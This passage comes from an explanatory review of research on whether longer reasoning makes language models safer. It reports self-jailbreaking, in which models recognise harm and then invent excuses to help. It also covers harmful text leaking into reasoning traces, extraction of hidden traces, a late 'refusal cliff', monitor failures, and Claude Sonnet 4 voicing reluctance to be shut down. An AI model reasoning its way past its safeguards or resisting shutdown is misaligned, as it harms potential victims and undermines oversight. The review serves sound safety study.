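| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 5.7 → 7.0 | 6.2 → 7.4 |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | Light | 18.8 → 27.2 | 6.7 → 9.2 |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | Heavy | Attack failed | 25.4 → 63.2 |

The heavily trained model gained most from the repetition. The lightly trained model gained much more when the distortions were small and therefore closer to its training data. Both results fit the hypothesis, but repeating an instruction is very different from deliberating.

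A second test came closer to deliberation by asking models to describe a distorted image before classifying it. Accuracy rose from 62% to 73% for the heavily trained model, from 56% to 65.5% for the lightly trained one, and from 38% to 44.5% for the untrained one. The researchers didn't count the untrained model's gain as statistically significant, but 200 images are too few to reliably distinguish its 6.5-point gain from the lightly trained model's 9.5. Two much larger models without this training gained 5 points (72 billion parameters) and half a point (90 billion), which suggests that size can't substitute for the training.

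The most relevant test used a true reasoning model, a version of InternVL 3.5 built on GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers forced it to think about each image for up to thousands of tokens. The extra thinking led to little improvement at first, but to a significant improvement after they retrained the part of the model that reads images. Because the rest of the model stayed the same, this is stronger evidence than a comparison of different models.

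Some versions that the researchers trained more heavily against attacks started with higher accuracy on distorted images but improved less with further thinking, so the most robust models don't always gain the most. The researchers suggest that this training had already produced most of the available gain.

All of these tests used images, so we don't yet know whether the hypothesis holds for harmful requests in text. The results from long texts are compatible with it, because extra effort helped a great deal when each fragment was ordinary language that the model could read and only the combination was unusual. But researchers have no agreed way to measure how far the components of a written request are from a model's training data, whereas they can measure how far an attacker has distorted an image. Without such a measure for text, almost any result could be made to fit the hypothesis.

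### When other people can see or use the trace

All the benefits of longer thinking described so far concern the final answer. Wu and colleagues also examined the reasoning traces and found that longer thinking made them more likely to contain something an attacker might want. In the prompt-injection test, the share of traces without such content from R1-Qwen-14B, a small version of R1, fell from about 90% with 100 thinking tokens to below 20% with 16,000. On harmful requests, the share fell by 20 to 40 percentage points across the models.

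A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that each token has at least a small chance *p* of revealing something harmful or secret. The chance that a trace of *L* tokens reveals it somewhere is then at least:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*L*

If each token in a reasoning trace has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of introducing dangerous content, a trace of 100 tokens has about a 1% chance of containing some, and a trace of 16,000 tokens has about an 80% chance. In a real trace, the risk varies from token to token. For example, once a model has settled on a refusal, it may be unlikely to write anything dangerous. But extending a trace doesn't remove what it already contains, so the chance that it contains dangerous content can only stay the same or grow.

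How much it matters that a reasoning trace contains sensitive or dangerous text depends on the attacker's aim. A model may write a password in its trace to remind itself not to reveal it, and anyone who can read the trace then has the password. Dangerous instructions in a visible trace are also useful to an attacker, even if the model refuses in its final answer. But an attacker who wants to change the final answer through prompt injection gains nothing from a trace that only mentions the inserted instruction. The leading companies hide their traces, which removes most of the problem, but participants in a public competition extracted hidden reasoning from o1-preview and o1-mini at least ten times each.

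Hiding the trace doesn't help if the model can act while still thinking. Some reasoning models call software tools partway through their traces, and a harmful call takes effect regardless of the final answer. Wu and colleagues simulated this by telling open models that they could make such calls in their reasoning. As the thinking budget rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens, the share of attacks that a Phi-4 reasoning model resisted fell from 100% to about 87%. The models had no real tools and no training in using them this way, so the size of the effect may differ in commercial agents.

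## How can longer reasoning lead to a worse decision?

A reasoning model can recognise that a request is harmful and then find a reason to help anyway. It can also accept a convenient conclusion or be distracted by irrelevant details. Experiments have produced all of these failures, mostly in small open models. They usually seem to result from how the model learned to reason in training, but if it learned to reason badly, reasoning for longer can make the outcome worse.

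### Inventing a harmless purpose

In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2026) describe models whose own reasoning leads them to bypass their safeguards, without any trickery by the user. In one example, a user asks for a plan to steal customers' credit card details from a shop. The model notes that this is a serious crime, considers whether the user is a security professional testing the shop's defences, though the request doesn't mention security testing, and then writes the plan. In other cases, the model assumes that the user is writing fiction, doing research or just curious.

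Researchers tested nine open reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, including small versions of DeepSeek's R1 and models from Microsoft and Nvidia. Developers had built these by further training ordinary models in mathematics, science or code. On StrongREJECT, a set of 313 openly harmful requests, the original models had attack success rates below 5%, while the reasoning models' rates ranged from 60% to 95%. The threshold for success was low (2 on a scale from 1 to 5), so these rates include answers that gave only limited help. The researchers used GPT-5 to classify the reasoning traces, and it identified self-jailbreaking in 20% to 60% of the successful cases.

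In more than 85% of self-jailbreaking cases, the model still correctly identified the request as harmful or illegal in its reasoning trace. When Yong and Bach asked three of the models to classify the requests, the models labelled 95% to 99% of them unsafe. The excuses don't seem to come from the training data. One of the models, s1.1, was trained on only 1,000 reasoning examples, and the researchers found none of the excuses' common phrases, such as "maybe the user", in that data.

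To find out how the excuses affect the model, Yong and Bach examined s1.1-7B's internal activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. From these they derived one score for the model's tendency to comply and another for how harmful it rates the request. After a self-jailbreaking sentence, the compliance score rose by 3.1 on average and the harmfulness score fell by 2.9. When they had the model rewrite that sentence until it no longer contained an excuse, leaving the earlier text unchanged, both scores barely moved. In a separate test, artificially raising the harmfulness score after an excuse made the model refuse more often.

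The excuses therefore affect the model's internal state, but they can't explain the whole rise in harmful answers. Even if every self-jailbreaking case would otherwise have ended in refusal, each reasoning model would still have had an ASR of at least 24%. At the end of the prompt, before any thinking, s1.1-7B already had a far higher compliance score than its original model.

As a remedy, Yong and Bach added 50 examples of safety reasoning to s1.1's 1,000 training examples and retrained the model. It then refused over 95% of harmful requests and did as well as before on mathematics and science. In about 37% of its safe responses, the model refused even though its reasoning trace still contained an excuse for complying. The main tests of the remedy included no harmless requests, so they don't show whether the model also began to refuse more of those.

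### Recognising the harm and helping anyway

Mao and colleagues also use the term "self-jailbreak", but more broadly, for any case in which the model recognises a risk and later overrides that judgement. In their tests on WildJailbreak, self-jailbreaks accounted for nearly 80% of the unsafe answers they analysed, and for 93.7% of those from R1. In the remaining cases, the model never recognised the harm. The researchers sorted the self-jailbreaks of five models into three categories.

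| Category | What the model does | Share of self-jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Assumes that adding a warning makes the answer acceptable | 57–59% |
| Benign reframing | Reinterprets the request as harmless, for instance as educational | 37–41% |
| Logical fallacies | Makes mistakes in following complicated or contradictory conditions in the prompt | 2–5% |

Benign reframing is the category closest to what Yong and Bach describe. It accounts for about 38% of R1's unsafe answers, within their range of 20% to 60%. The two studies therefore agree more closely than their headline figures suggest.

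In the larger "warning" category, the model can recognize the danger throughout and still overestimate what a warning can achieve. A warning may be enough for a question about painkiller doses, but it doesn't make a plan for theft any harder to use. Thinking longer about the user's intentions wouldn't correct this mistake, because the model has already judged them correctly.

This distinction may help explain why more reasoning effort made GPT-OSS-120B safer when harmful requests were scattered through long texts. According to *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, most of the model's unsafe responses at low effort came from not recognising that the assembled request was harmful. Higher effort reduced these failures but had less effect on cases where the model gave a warning and then helped.

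### Shortcuts in the reasoning

A model can reason at length and still be careless. *When Thinking Backfires* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) identified three "effort-minimizing" patterns in models' reasoning. A model may look for support for its first idea instead of re-examining it, rely on familiar options, or settle for doing only part of what the user asked.

The researchers first inserted a sentence at the start of the model's thinking that committed it to one of these patterns. This raised the share of harmful answers by about 10 percentage points on average across eight open models. But their example sentence also has the model say that it will "solve the request", which could itself encourage compliance.

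A training experiment gives better evidence. The researchers took long worked solutions to school mathematics problems and had GPT-4o-mini produce two versions of similar length, one with the shortcuts and one without. Neither version contained anything harmful. They trained each model on one of the two versions and measured the change in its rate of harmful answers, in percentage points.

| Model | Trained without shortcuts | Trained with shortcuts |
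|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | −5.7 | +22.2 |
| Phi3.5-Mini | −6.8 | +21.3 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.3 | +7.7 |
| OLMo2-1B | +1.0 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | −2.1 | +21.1 |
| Phi3.5-MoE | −0.7 | +5.7 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | +29.2 | +36.0 |
| OLMoE-7x1B | −0.7 | +4.6 |

The shortcuts made the outcome worse in seven of the eight models, and the average difference was 13 points. Mixtral became much less safe even without them, so they aren't the only cause. In another test, the models trained on the same kind of mathematics text but only had to copy parts of it. Their rate of harmful answers hardly changed, which suggests that learning to reason matters more than exposure to the text.

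### What changes inside the network

Yan and colleagues suggest that refusal and mathematical reasoning depend on some of the same neurons, the individual units of the network. To find the neurons involved in refusal, they compared each harmful request with a slightly reworded version that the model was sure to reject, and selected the neurons that became most active on the reworded one. Switching off these neurons raised the rate of harmful answers by 13.3 points and lowered mathematical accuracy by 18.2 points. Switching off random neurons lowered the rate of harmful answers by 2.2 points and mathematical accuracy by 7.3. Training that adjusts the shared neurons for mathematics could therefore weaken refusal by accident.

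They measured this conflict with a score called Reciprocal Activation Shift:

RAS = 2*sm* / (*s* + *m*)

Here *s* is how much the neurons' activity shrinks on harmful requests after training, and *m* is how much it grows on mathematics. The score is high only if both are large. Across checkpoints saved during training, the score's correlation with the rise in harmful answers averaged 0.65 in four models, ranging from 0.30 to 0.89. For random neurons, the average was 0.06, so general drift during training is unlikely to explain the correlation.

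Another mechanism operates while the model is answering. When Qwen3-4B has thinking turned off, its input contains an empty space where the trace would go. Just before the answer starts, certain attention heads, the parts of the network that control which earlier tokens influence the next one, focus on this space. Removing these heads weakened the internal signal of refusal more than removing random heads did. With thinking on, the same heads focus elsewhere. The empty space may have become a cue for refusal that a full trace doesn't provide. That would fit the results of switching thinking on and off in Qwen3, but the effect may be specific to how Qwen3 marks an empty trace.

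Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, found that training on harmless reasoning data made only some of the models they tested less safe without also making them worse at reasoning. This happened in Qwen2.5-3B, whose rate of harmful answers rose from 10% to 20%, and in Qwen2.5-7B, whose rate rose from 13% to 25%. It didn't happen in a 14-billion-parameter model from the same family or in small models from Google and Mistral. Some of these were ruled out because their reasoning got worse, so they may still have become less safe.

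In the two affected models, a simple classifier could still use the internal activations to tell harmful requests from harmless ones with 98% accuracy. But a second classifier could no longer predict refusals better than always guessing the more common outcome. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the models still recognise harm but no longer act on it, as in self-jailbreaking. They then repeated the training with a penalty for moving the activations along the direction that separates refusal from compliance. This restored safety and preserved the models' scores on reasoning tests.

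### Distraction and drift

Longer reasoning can also worsen answers to harmless requests. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, designed tasks to produce this effect. In the simplest task, the prompt says that the user has an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant statistics or computer code, and asks how many fruits there are (always 2).

The researchers compared different lengths of reasoning in two setups. In the "controlled" setup, they asked for a particular amount of reasoning. In the "natural" setup, they let the model determine the amount, collected five responses to each question and ranked them from shortest to longest. When the prompt included irrelevant statistics, Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with long reasoning in both setups. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3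 varied less.

When the prompt had five distractions, R1's accuracy fell from 70% in its shortest natural responses to 30% in its longest. This drop did not appear in the controlled version. As in OpenAI's attack tests, the extra length may therefore have been a result of the errors rather than their cause, since a response that goes wrong early may take longer to finish.

In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. As Claude Opus 4 thought longer, it gave less weight to hours of study, the best predictor, and more to sleep and stress. Including a few solved examples in the prompt largely corrected this. A model judging a doubtful request could similarly give less weight to a revealing clue and more to one that only sounds relevant, but the study didn't test that.

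"Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute" tested models on 15 sets of questions related to AI safety. One set, Survival Instinct, tests whether a model objects to being turned off or replaced. As Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning grew longer, the share of its answers that accepted being turned off or replaced fell from 60% to 47%. For o3, the share rose from 72% to 76%, and for R1 it stayed at about 71% to 72%. Without reasoning, Sonnet 4 tended to say that it had no sense of self-preservation. With a large reasoning budget, it often wrote about reluctance to stop existing, while questioning whether that preference was real or simulated.

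Most of the other safety questions showed flat or noisy trends. With so many combinations of models and questions, a few trends could appear by chance, and Gema and colleagues chose Survival Instinct for closer study because its pattern was clear. The Survival Instinct questions also measure what a model says about being turned off, not what it would do to prevent it.

These results come from models released by mid-2025 and may not apply to newer ones. In Anthropic's later tests of Claude Opus 4.6, thinking slightly improved decisions about harmful and harmless requests, but those tests didn't cover distraction or self-preservation.

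### Harmful text behind a safe answer

A model can reach the right decision and still write something dangerous in its reasoning. *Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 reasoning models on about 41,000 prompts each. Two judge models scored every reasoning trace and every answer from 1 to 5 on 20 safety principles, and an average score of 4 or more on any principle counted as unsafe. A "leak" is an unsafe trace followed by a safe answer, and an "escape" is the reverse. In one leak, a model considered in detail how someone might poison food, then refused to help.

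| Model | Leaks | Escapes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMath-Zero-7B | 3.05% | 0.63% |
| R1, 1.5-billion-parameter version | 1.57% | 1.69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.49% | 0.20% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.24% | 0.06% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.08% | 0.11% |
| R1, full size | 0.06% | 0.03% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.02% | 0.03% |

Leaks were rare in most models, and in six of the 15 they were less common than escapes. The average trace was more severe than the average answer in every model, but the largest gap was only 0.028 points. Google and Anthropic usually provide only summaries of their models' thinking, so these figures could understate the harmful text in the original traces.

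In SafeRBench, Gao and colleagues used only harmful requests and found much more harmful text in reasoning traces. The share of each trace that directly supplied harmful content ranged from 1.85% in Qwen3-32B to 41.25% in the smallest R1 model. Models with a larger share usually gave riskier final answers, with a correlation of 0.92 across the 19 models.

Filters can catch some of this text, but traces are harder for them to classify. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models built to detect unsafe content. Fourteen of them did best on prompts, less well on final answers and worst on traces. The best had an F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, of 84.3% on traces and 86.1% on answers. In the test data, 46% of the traces were unsafe, but this is not a normal rate because the researchers had included versions of models with their refusals deliberately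 removed.

A leak matters if other people can read the trace, including in stored logs, or if a product passes the trace to another program. Kim and Kumar's proposed training, which rewards exploring harmful ideas in the trace, therefore makes sense only if the developer can keep the trace private.

### Is the problem length or training?

One could object that these findings reflect bad training and that longer reasoning itself does no harm. Testing this requires changing either the training or the length of the reasoning while keeping the other the same.

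Two experiments come close to changing only the training. Yong and Bach allowed 500 thinking tokens in their safety tests before and after adding the 50 safety examples, and the ASR fell sharply. Yan and colleagues kept their two sets of training solutions at a similar length, and the version with shortcuts did much more damage. Mao and colleagues retrained Qwen3-32B on reasoning traces after correcting the faulty steps in them. Its average ASR on five tests fell from 39.8% to 6.1%, while its average score on reasoning tests fell by less than one point. This result is less decisive because they didn't hold the length of thinking constant.

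*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) trained models on the same mathematics questions and final solutions, with or without long reasoning traces. Training with the traces raised the attack success rate much more than training without them. Self-justifying excuses appeared in 67.3% of the models' responses to harmful requests after training with traces, 31.0% after training without them and 6.3% before either kind of training. The comparison rules out the mathematics itself as the main cause. But a model trained on long traces also learns to write them, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the training from the effect of thinking longer.

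*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) varied only the length of reasoning, limiting the thinking of R1 models of three sizes to various amounts from 1,024 tokens down to none. On StrongREJECT, the attack success rate (ASR) fell fairly steadily as the limit tightened. On WildJailbreak, it stayed high until the limit was below 32 tokens, then dropped sharply. Reasoning length therefore affects ASR in these models, but some of the drop could come from models losing the ability to work out a harmful answer, or from refusing more requests of every kind.

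GPT-OSS-120B became safer with more reasoning effort, and extra thinking barely changed how often Qwen3-8B refused harmful requests, so longer thinking does not seem harmful in itself. Training seems to determine whether more thinking makes a decision better or worse, and length affects how large the change is. A strict limit on thinking may therefore protect users of a model that tends to reason its way into helping with harmful requests, but it could stop a better-trained model from detecting a hidden danger.

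## When is the decision to refuse or comply made?

After a reasoning model has written just one token of its trace, a simple classifier can usually predict whether the model will refuse the request. But for some requests, the same model refuses after some traces and complies after others, so what it writes in the trace affects the outcome. In some models with weak safeguards, an internal leaning towards refusal lasts almost to the end of the trace and then drops sharply. Much of this evidence comes from two seemingly contradictory 2026 studies of open models.

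### Predicting the outcome from the first token

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, by Ri, Panigrahi and Arora of Princeton University, tests Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers used 2,500 harmful prompts, most of them written to get past a model's safeguards, and several thousand harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. A final answer counted as a refusal if at least three of four automatic moderation tools judged it to be one.

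For each response, the researchers recorded the model's internal activations at the first token of the trace. They trained a simple classifier to predict from these activations whether the answer would be a refusal, and tested it on prompts not used in training. Their main measure was AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that the classifier gives a higher refusal score to a randomly chosen refusal than to a randomly chosen compliant response. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

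When harmful and harmless prompts were scored separately, the AUROC ranged from 0.84 to 0.95 across the four models. The classifier's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on refusals and on compliances, ranged from 76% to 88%. A classifier given the first word of the trace instead of the activations did little better than chance, so the information must come from the model's processing of the prompt.

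The researchers also trained classifiers at 20 points in the input. The signal was weak through most of the user's message and rose sharply at the end. Some rise is expected, because a model can't judge a request it hasn't finished reading. Still, the signal is present before the trace begins.

### How firmly a partial trace fixes the answer

A second test measures how much the outcome can still vary after the model has done some of its thinking. The researchers had each model write eight traces per prompt and cut each trace off after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of its length. They then drew eight final answers from each shortened trace. If *q* is the share of those answers that refuse, then:

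continuation variance = 4*q*(1 − *q*)

If six of the eight answers are refusals, *q* is 0.75 and the continuation variance is 4 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.75. The variance is 0 if all eight agree and 1 if they split four to four. Eight fair coin flips would give 0.875 on average, because they often don't split evenly.

After a fifth of the trace, the average was already below 0.2 in all four models, and it fell further as the traces grew longer. The researchers conclude that the rest of the thinking mostly follows a course the model has already set.

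An average this low can still include a group of undecided cases. If the answers were coin flips for 20% of the shortened traces and unanimous for the rest, the average would be 0.2 × 0.875 = 0.175. The measure also shows only whether the eight answers agree with one another, not whether they match the answer the model would give after the full trace. A model that complied all eight times after a fifth of the trace and refused all eight times after the full trace would score 0 at both points.

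Outcomes shifted somewhat as the traces grew longer. Three of the models tended to comply more often with both harmful and harmless prompts, while GPT-OSS-20B refused more of both. Forcing the models to continue past their natural stopping point changed little.

### Changes of stance in the text

A model can seem undecided in its trace. For example, it might call a question about drug doses dangerous, suggest that the user is probably a nurse, and then return to the danger. To find out whether such shifts affect the answer, the researchers collected four traces for each of 500 prompts. Three language models labelled every sentence as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance or neutral. Their agreement was fairly good (Fleiss' kappa of 0.64), and all three disagreed with each other on only 1.3% of sentences.

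Wherever the text switched between refusing and complying, the researchers cut the trace just before and just after the switch and sampled 100 answers from each version. If the refusal rates of the two versions didn't differ significantly, they classed the switch as "performative". The table shows the average number of switches per trace and each model's error rates on harmful and harmless prompts.

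| Model | ASR | ORR | Stance changes per trace | Changes with a significant effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% | 6.0% | 1.20 | 0.10 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% | 21.2% | 1.43 | 0.19 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% | 38.5% | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% | 44.9% | 0.32 | 0.09 |

Only 15% to 34% of traces contained any change of stance, and 71% to 92% of the changes had no significant effect on the answers. About three-quarters came when the outcome was already "locked", meaning that at least 95% of the answers drawn just before the change gave the same verdict. GPT-OSS-20B changed stance least often, but its changes were the most likely to have a significant effect. Significant changes nearly always moved the answers in the direction that the text implied (87% to 98% of cases).

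The test would miss some smaller effects. With 100 answers on each side, a rise in the refusal rate from 50% to 60% would usually not be statistically significant. The test also covers only traces that switch between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance. It excludes traces that lean towards refusal throughout, even if the first sentence determined the outcome.

### Does thinking change the verdict?

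The researchers also compared each model's usual verdict with and without thinking, using the majority verdict from 32 responses to each prompt in each mode. The verdict stayed the same for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt. Thinking made Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning more compliant overall and GPT-OSS-20B more likely to refuse. No model improved on both attack success rate and over-refusal rate with thinking, and the safety methods the researchers tried also mostly reduced one error while increasing the other.

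Thinking can change how often a model refuses without changing its majority verdict. For example, a model that refused 17 times out of 32 without thinking and 31 times with it would have the same verdict in both cases. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison, counting any shift in the refusal rate, and reached much the same conclusion, with Phi-4-Reasoning as a mild exception.

The result may not apply to models with different training. In Anthropic's tests of four Claude models, thinking reduced both kinds of error in five of eight comparisons. Those tests also used different prompts, and on the Princeton prompts the four open models could hardly tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Qwen3-8B, for example, had a Cal of only 0.07.

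### Replacing one trace with another

In the resampling test described earlier, Yamaguchi and colleagues used up to five traces per prompt and drew five answers from each. GPT-OSS-20B refused so many of the original prompts that they added another 500 borderline ones. The table gives the average standard deviation of the compliance scores.

| Model | All answers to a prompt | Answers sharing a trace | Reduction |
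|---|---|---|---|
| R1, 8-billion Llama version | 0.212 | 0.108 | 49% |
| R1, 7-billion Qwen version | 0.230 | 0.118 | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 | 38% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 | 93% |

Part of the reduction is due to the smaller groups. If a model complied with a prompt 5% of the time, whichever trace it wrote, the standard deviation would average about 0.18 across 25 answers but only 0.09 within groups of five, because most groups would contain no compliant answer. This effect could explain some of the reduction in the first three models, but it can't explain the near-total reduction in GPT-OSS-20B.

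Individual prompts give clearer evidence. For one plainly harmful request, the researchers sampled ten answers from each of five reasoning traces by the Llama version of R1. All ten answers were refusals for three of the traces and fully compliant for the other two. If 40% of a model's traces lead to compliance in this way, a user who sends the same request three times has a 78% chance of getting at least one compliant answer.

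To find where in a trace these outcomes are decided, the researchers selected 32 prompts per model for which the verdict varied widely between traces but very little within a single trace. They kept the first sentence of a trace, then the first two, and so on, and had the model write the rest of the trace and the answer ten times from each point.

In the Llama version of R1, the variation dropped sharply near the start, often after a single sentence. Two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning could lead to opposite outcomes. For one request, the average compliance score over 15 attempts was 0.98 after one opening and 0.00 after another. Sometimes the only difference was a slight one: one opening treated the request as someone else's question, and the other treated it as a task to get on with. This pattern was not consistent, however. The same openings had broadly similar effects in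 the Qwen version of R1, possibly because both small models learned the same associations from the full-size R1's traces.

In GPT-OSS-20B, the variation decreased gradually over the whole trace. That looks more like deliberation, in which each step makes one outcome more likely. The researchers suggest that a model trained to imitate traces may learn what deliberation looks like without learning to use it. But the two models also differ in size, and only GPT-OSS-20B's safety training taught it to reason over written rules, so the comparison can't identify the cause.

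The researchers also tested removing a single pattern from the models' activations, which reliably disables refusal in ordinary chat models. In the reasoning models, this disabled refusal less reliably and typically lowered scores on ordinary reasoning tests by 5% to 30%. Refusal therefore seems to be less separate from the rest of the reasoning in these models than in chat models.

### Do the two studies conflict?

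Both studies tested Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, and they used nearly the same measure of how much answers vary once the trace is fixed. One used continuation variance at the full length of the trace, and the other used the standard deviation among answers that share a trace. Both found little variation. The Princeton researchers treat this as evidence that the model committed early, while Yamaguchi and colleagues treat it as evidence that the trace influences the outcome. Both interpretations can be right if the model commits in the first part of the trace. An opening sentence that settles the outcome would fall within the first fifth of most traces.

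The classifier's accuracy is also consistent with the trace deciding the outcome for some requests. Suppose 80% of prompts are settled before the trace begins, and the classifier gets all of them right. For the other 20%, suppose the model refuses half the time, depending on the trace, so the classifier can only guess. Its overall accuracy would be 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90%, slightly above the best balanced accuracy in the Princeton study.

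The second study suggests that such a group exists. The standard deviation for any one prompt can't be much above 0.5, so an average of 0.045 for GPT-OSS-20B means at least about 9% of prompts had scores that varied. The minimum is about 21% for Qwen3-8B and over 40% for the two R1 models. Some of this variation is between partial and full compliance, rather than between helping and refusing.

The most plausible reading is that many requests are decided early, while the outcome for a borderline minority depends on the reasoning trace. The researchers behind the closest analysis deliberately chose 32 borderline prompts, so the gradual pattern in GPT-OSS-20B doesn't show how the model handles a typical request. The Princeton averages mostly reflect typical requests and could easily hide the exceptions.

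Applying the first-token classifier and the resampling method to the same prompts would settle the matter, but neither team did this. If the reading is right, the classifier's confidence should be lowest on prompts where different traces lead to different decisions.

Research on questions with known answers supports the idea that the role of thinking depends on difficulty. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied the full-size R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. On a general-knowledge test, a classifier could predict the model's eventual answer from its activations long before the answer was apparent from the text of the trace. On graduate-level science questions, the classifier was much less accurate at first and improved gradually as the reasoning progressed. Stopping the model once the classifier was confident cut token use by up to 80% on the general-knowledge test but only 30%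 on the science questions, with similar accuracy.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that models often move from passing guesses to a stable answer in a single step, well before the thinking ends. Later steps don't change the probability of that answer. If safety decisions work the same way, a model would decide almost immediately whether to refuse an obvious request and would decide later on a borderline one. The study did not test requests that a model might refuse.

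### Predictable is not the same as decided

A classifier might predict a refusal by identifying the kind of request, even if the model has not yet decided how to respond.

A classifier could predict refusals on the Princeton prompts well above chance just by telling the collections apart, because GPT-OSS-20B wrongly refused 58% of the harmless prompts in one collection and only 3% in another. The researchers checked whether the first word of the trace could predict the outcome, but this doesn't test whether the wording of the prompt could. Comparison with a classifier trained only on the prompt's text would show how much the model's activations add to the prediction.

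A classifier can also pick up what the model is about to write instead of what it will eventually conclude. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested this in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, using logic puzzles with several candidate answers. They trained two classifiers on a small Qwen model's activations just before it named a wrong candidate in its written reasoning. One identified the candidate the model was about to name 97% of the time. The other identified the final answer only 22% of the time, compared with 19% for guessing.

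The pattern did not hold when Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice questions with thinking on. The final answer was much easier to read than the next candidate. They couldn't identify the reason because the model, the task and the type of classifier all changed between the two tests. For safety decisions, a first-token classifier may partly be detecting how the model will phrase its opening sentence. If that sentence determines whether the model refuses, the classifier would predict refusals well even though the model could still have opened differently.

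Readings from a single token can be unstable too. Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, tracked estimates of harm through the traces of seven open models with up to 32 billion parameters. On a scale from 0 to 1, the single-token estimate changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next. Classifiers that read only the last token had an average AUROC of 0.72 in predicting harmful answers, compared with 0.925 for classifiers that combined the whole trace. A high or low reading from one token in the middle of a trace is therefore poor evidence of what the model has decided. This doesn't directly undermine the first-token result, because the Princeton researchers trained a classifier for that one position.

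Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, trained a classifier on activations at the end of each sentence in the reasoning traces of small open models. After 20 sentences, it could predict whether an answer produced up to 50 sentences later would be safe. It did better than GPT-4.1 and a group of graduate students, who read the complete traces. Students who had studied labelled examples did worse than those who had not, apparently because they had learned to rely on superficial signs such as the length of the trace. A company could use such a classifier to stop a harmful response early, whether or not the model had already decided to give it.

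### A reversal just before the answer

Some models seem to lean towards refusal for most of the trace and then comply. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, trained a classifier to distinguish refusals from ordinary answers by the model's activations. They applied it at every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the trace to get a running "refusal score".

In models that did badly on safety tests, including small versions of R1, the score for harmful requests rose and stayed at about the level found in safer models. It then dropped abruptly over the last few tokens, a fixed sequence that closes the trace and opens the answer. The researchers call this drop the refusal cliff. Phi-4 and the thinking version of Qwen3 had little or no cliff. Cutting the thinking short made the cliff smaller and led to more refusals.

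The researchers traced the drop to a small set of attention heads that make the model less likely to refuse. Switching off about 3% of the heads lowered the attack success rate to below 10%. This intervention changed the answers, so it is stronger evidence than the classifier's readings alone that the final tokens affect the outcome.

The researchers also used the cliff to pick the 700 of 40,000 safety examples on which the score fell furthest, and trained two small R1 models on them. On a standard set of openly harmful requests, the ASR fell from 32% to 5% in one model and from 31% to 3% in the other. Training on all 40,000 lowered it to 2.5% and 1%. The comparison includes reasoning tests but no over-refusal rate, so the models may also have begun to refuse more harmless requests.

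A high refusal score in the middle of a trace may not mean that the model has decided to refuse. The classifier was trained on finished responses, so the score might only reflect text about danger. In that case, the model would have recognised the harm without ever deciding to refuse, much as in self-jailbreaking.

The cliff is compatible with early prediction. If a model reliably loses its leaning towards refusal at the last moment, an observer can predict from the start that it will comply. The cliff may also help explain why, in the Princeton study, the activations of traces ending in refusal and those ending in compliance were far apart at the first token, much closer through the middle, and far apart again at the end. One would expect this pattern if both kinds of trace contain a similar recognition of harm midway. The pattern also appeared in two models trained on R1's traces, although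 the two teams used different measures.

A late reversal can mislead someone monitoring a model, because a trace that appears to lead to a refusal can still end in a harmful answer. Chrabąszcz and colleagues found that the trace and the answer differed in harmfulness in 3% to 12% of cases, depending on the model and the prompts. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, their classifiers caught only about 40% of the cases in which the trace looked safe but the answer was harmful.

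## Can models be trained to reason about safety rules before they answer?

Developers can train a model to recall written safety rules and reason over them, and models trained this way refuse more harmful requests. In OpenAI's own tests, its o1 model refused more harmful requests without refusing more harmless ones. Other researchers have copied the method with modest resources by training small models to imitate a larger model's reasoning about rules. The best of these copies refuse openly harmful requests almost every time, but they are less reliable at refusing disguised ones, and some lose reasoning ability or refuse too many harmless requests.

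### How deliberative alignment works

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (December 2024) presented the method as a remedy for two weaknesses of earlier safety training. Chat models had no time to think through borderline cases before responding, and they were never shown the safety rules. People rate a model's answers in reinforcement learning from human feedback, and an AI model rates them against written principles in Anthropic's constitutional AI. Either way, the model being trained receives only the ratings and has to work out the rules from many examples.

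OpenAI's method has four steps:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data.
2. It gives this model requests sorted by safety category, with the relevant rules in the prompt, and the model writes a trace and an answer for each. A judge model that also sees the rules scores the results, and OpenAI discards the poor ones.
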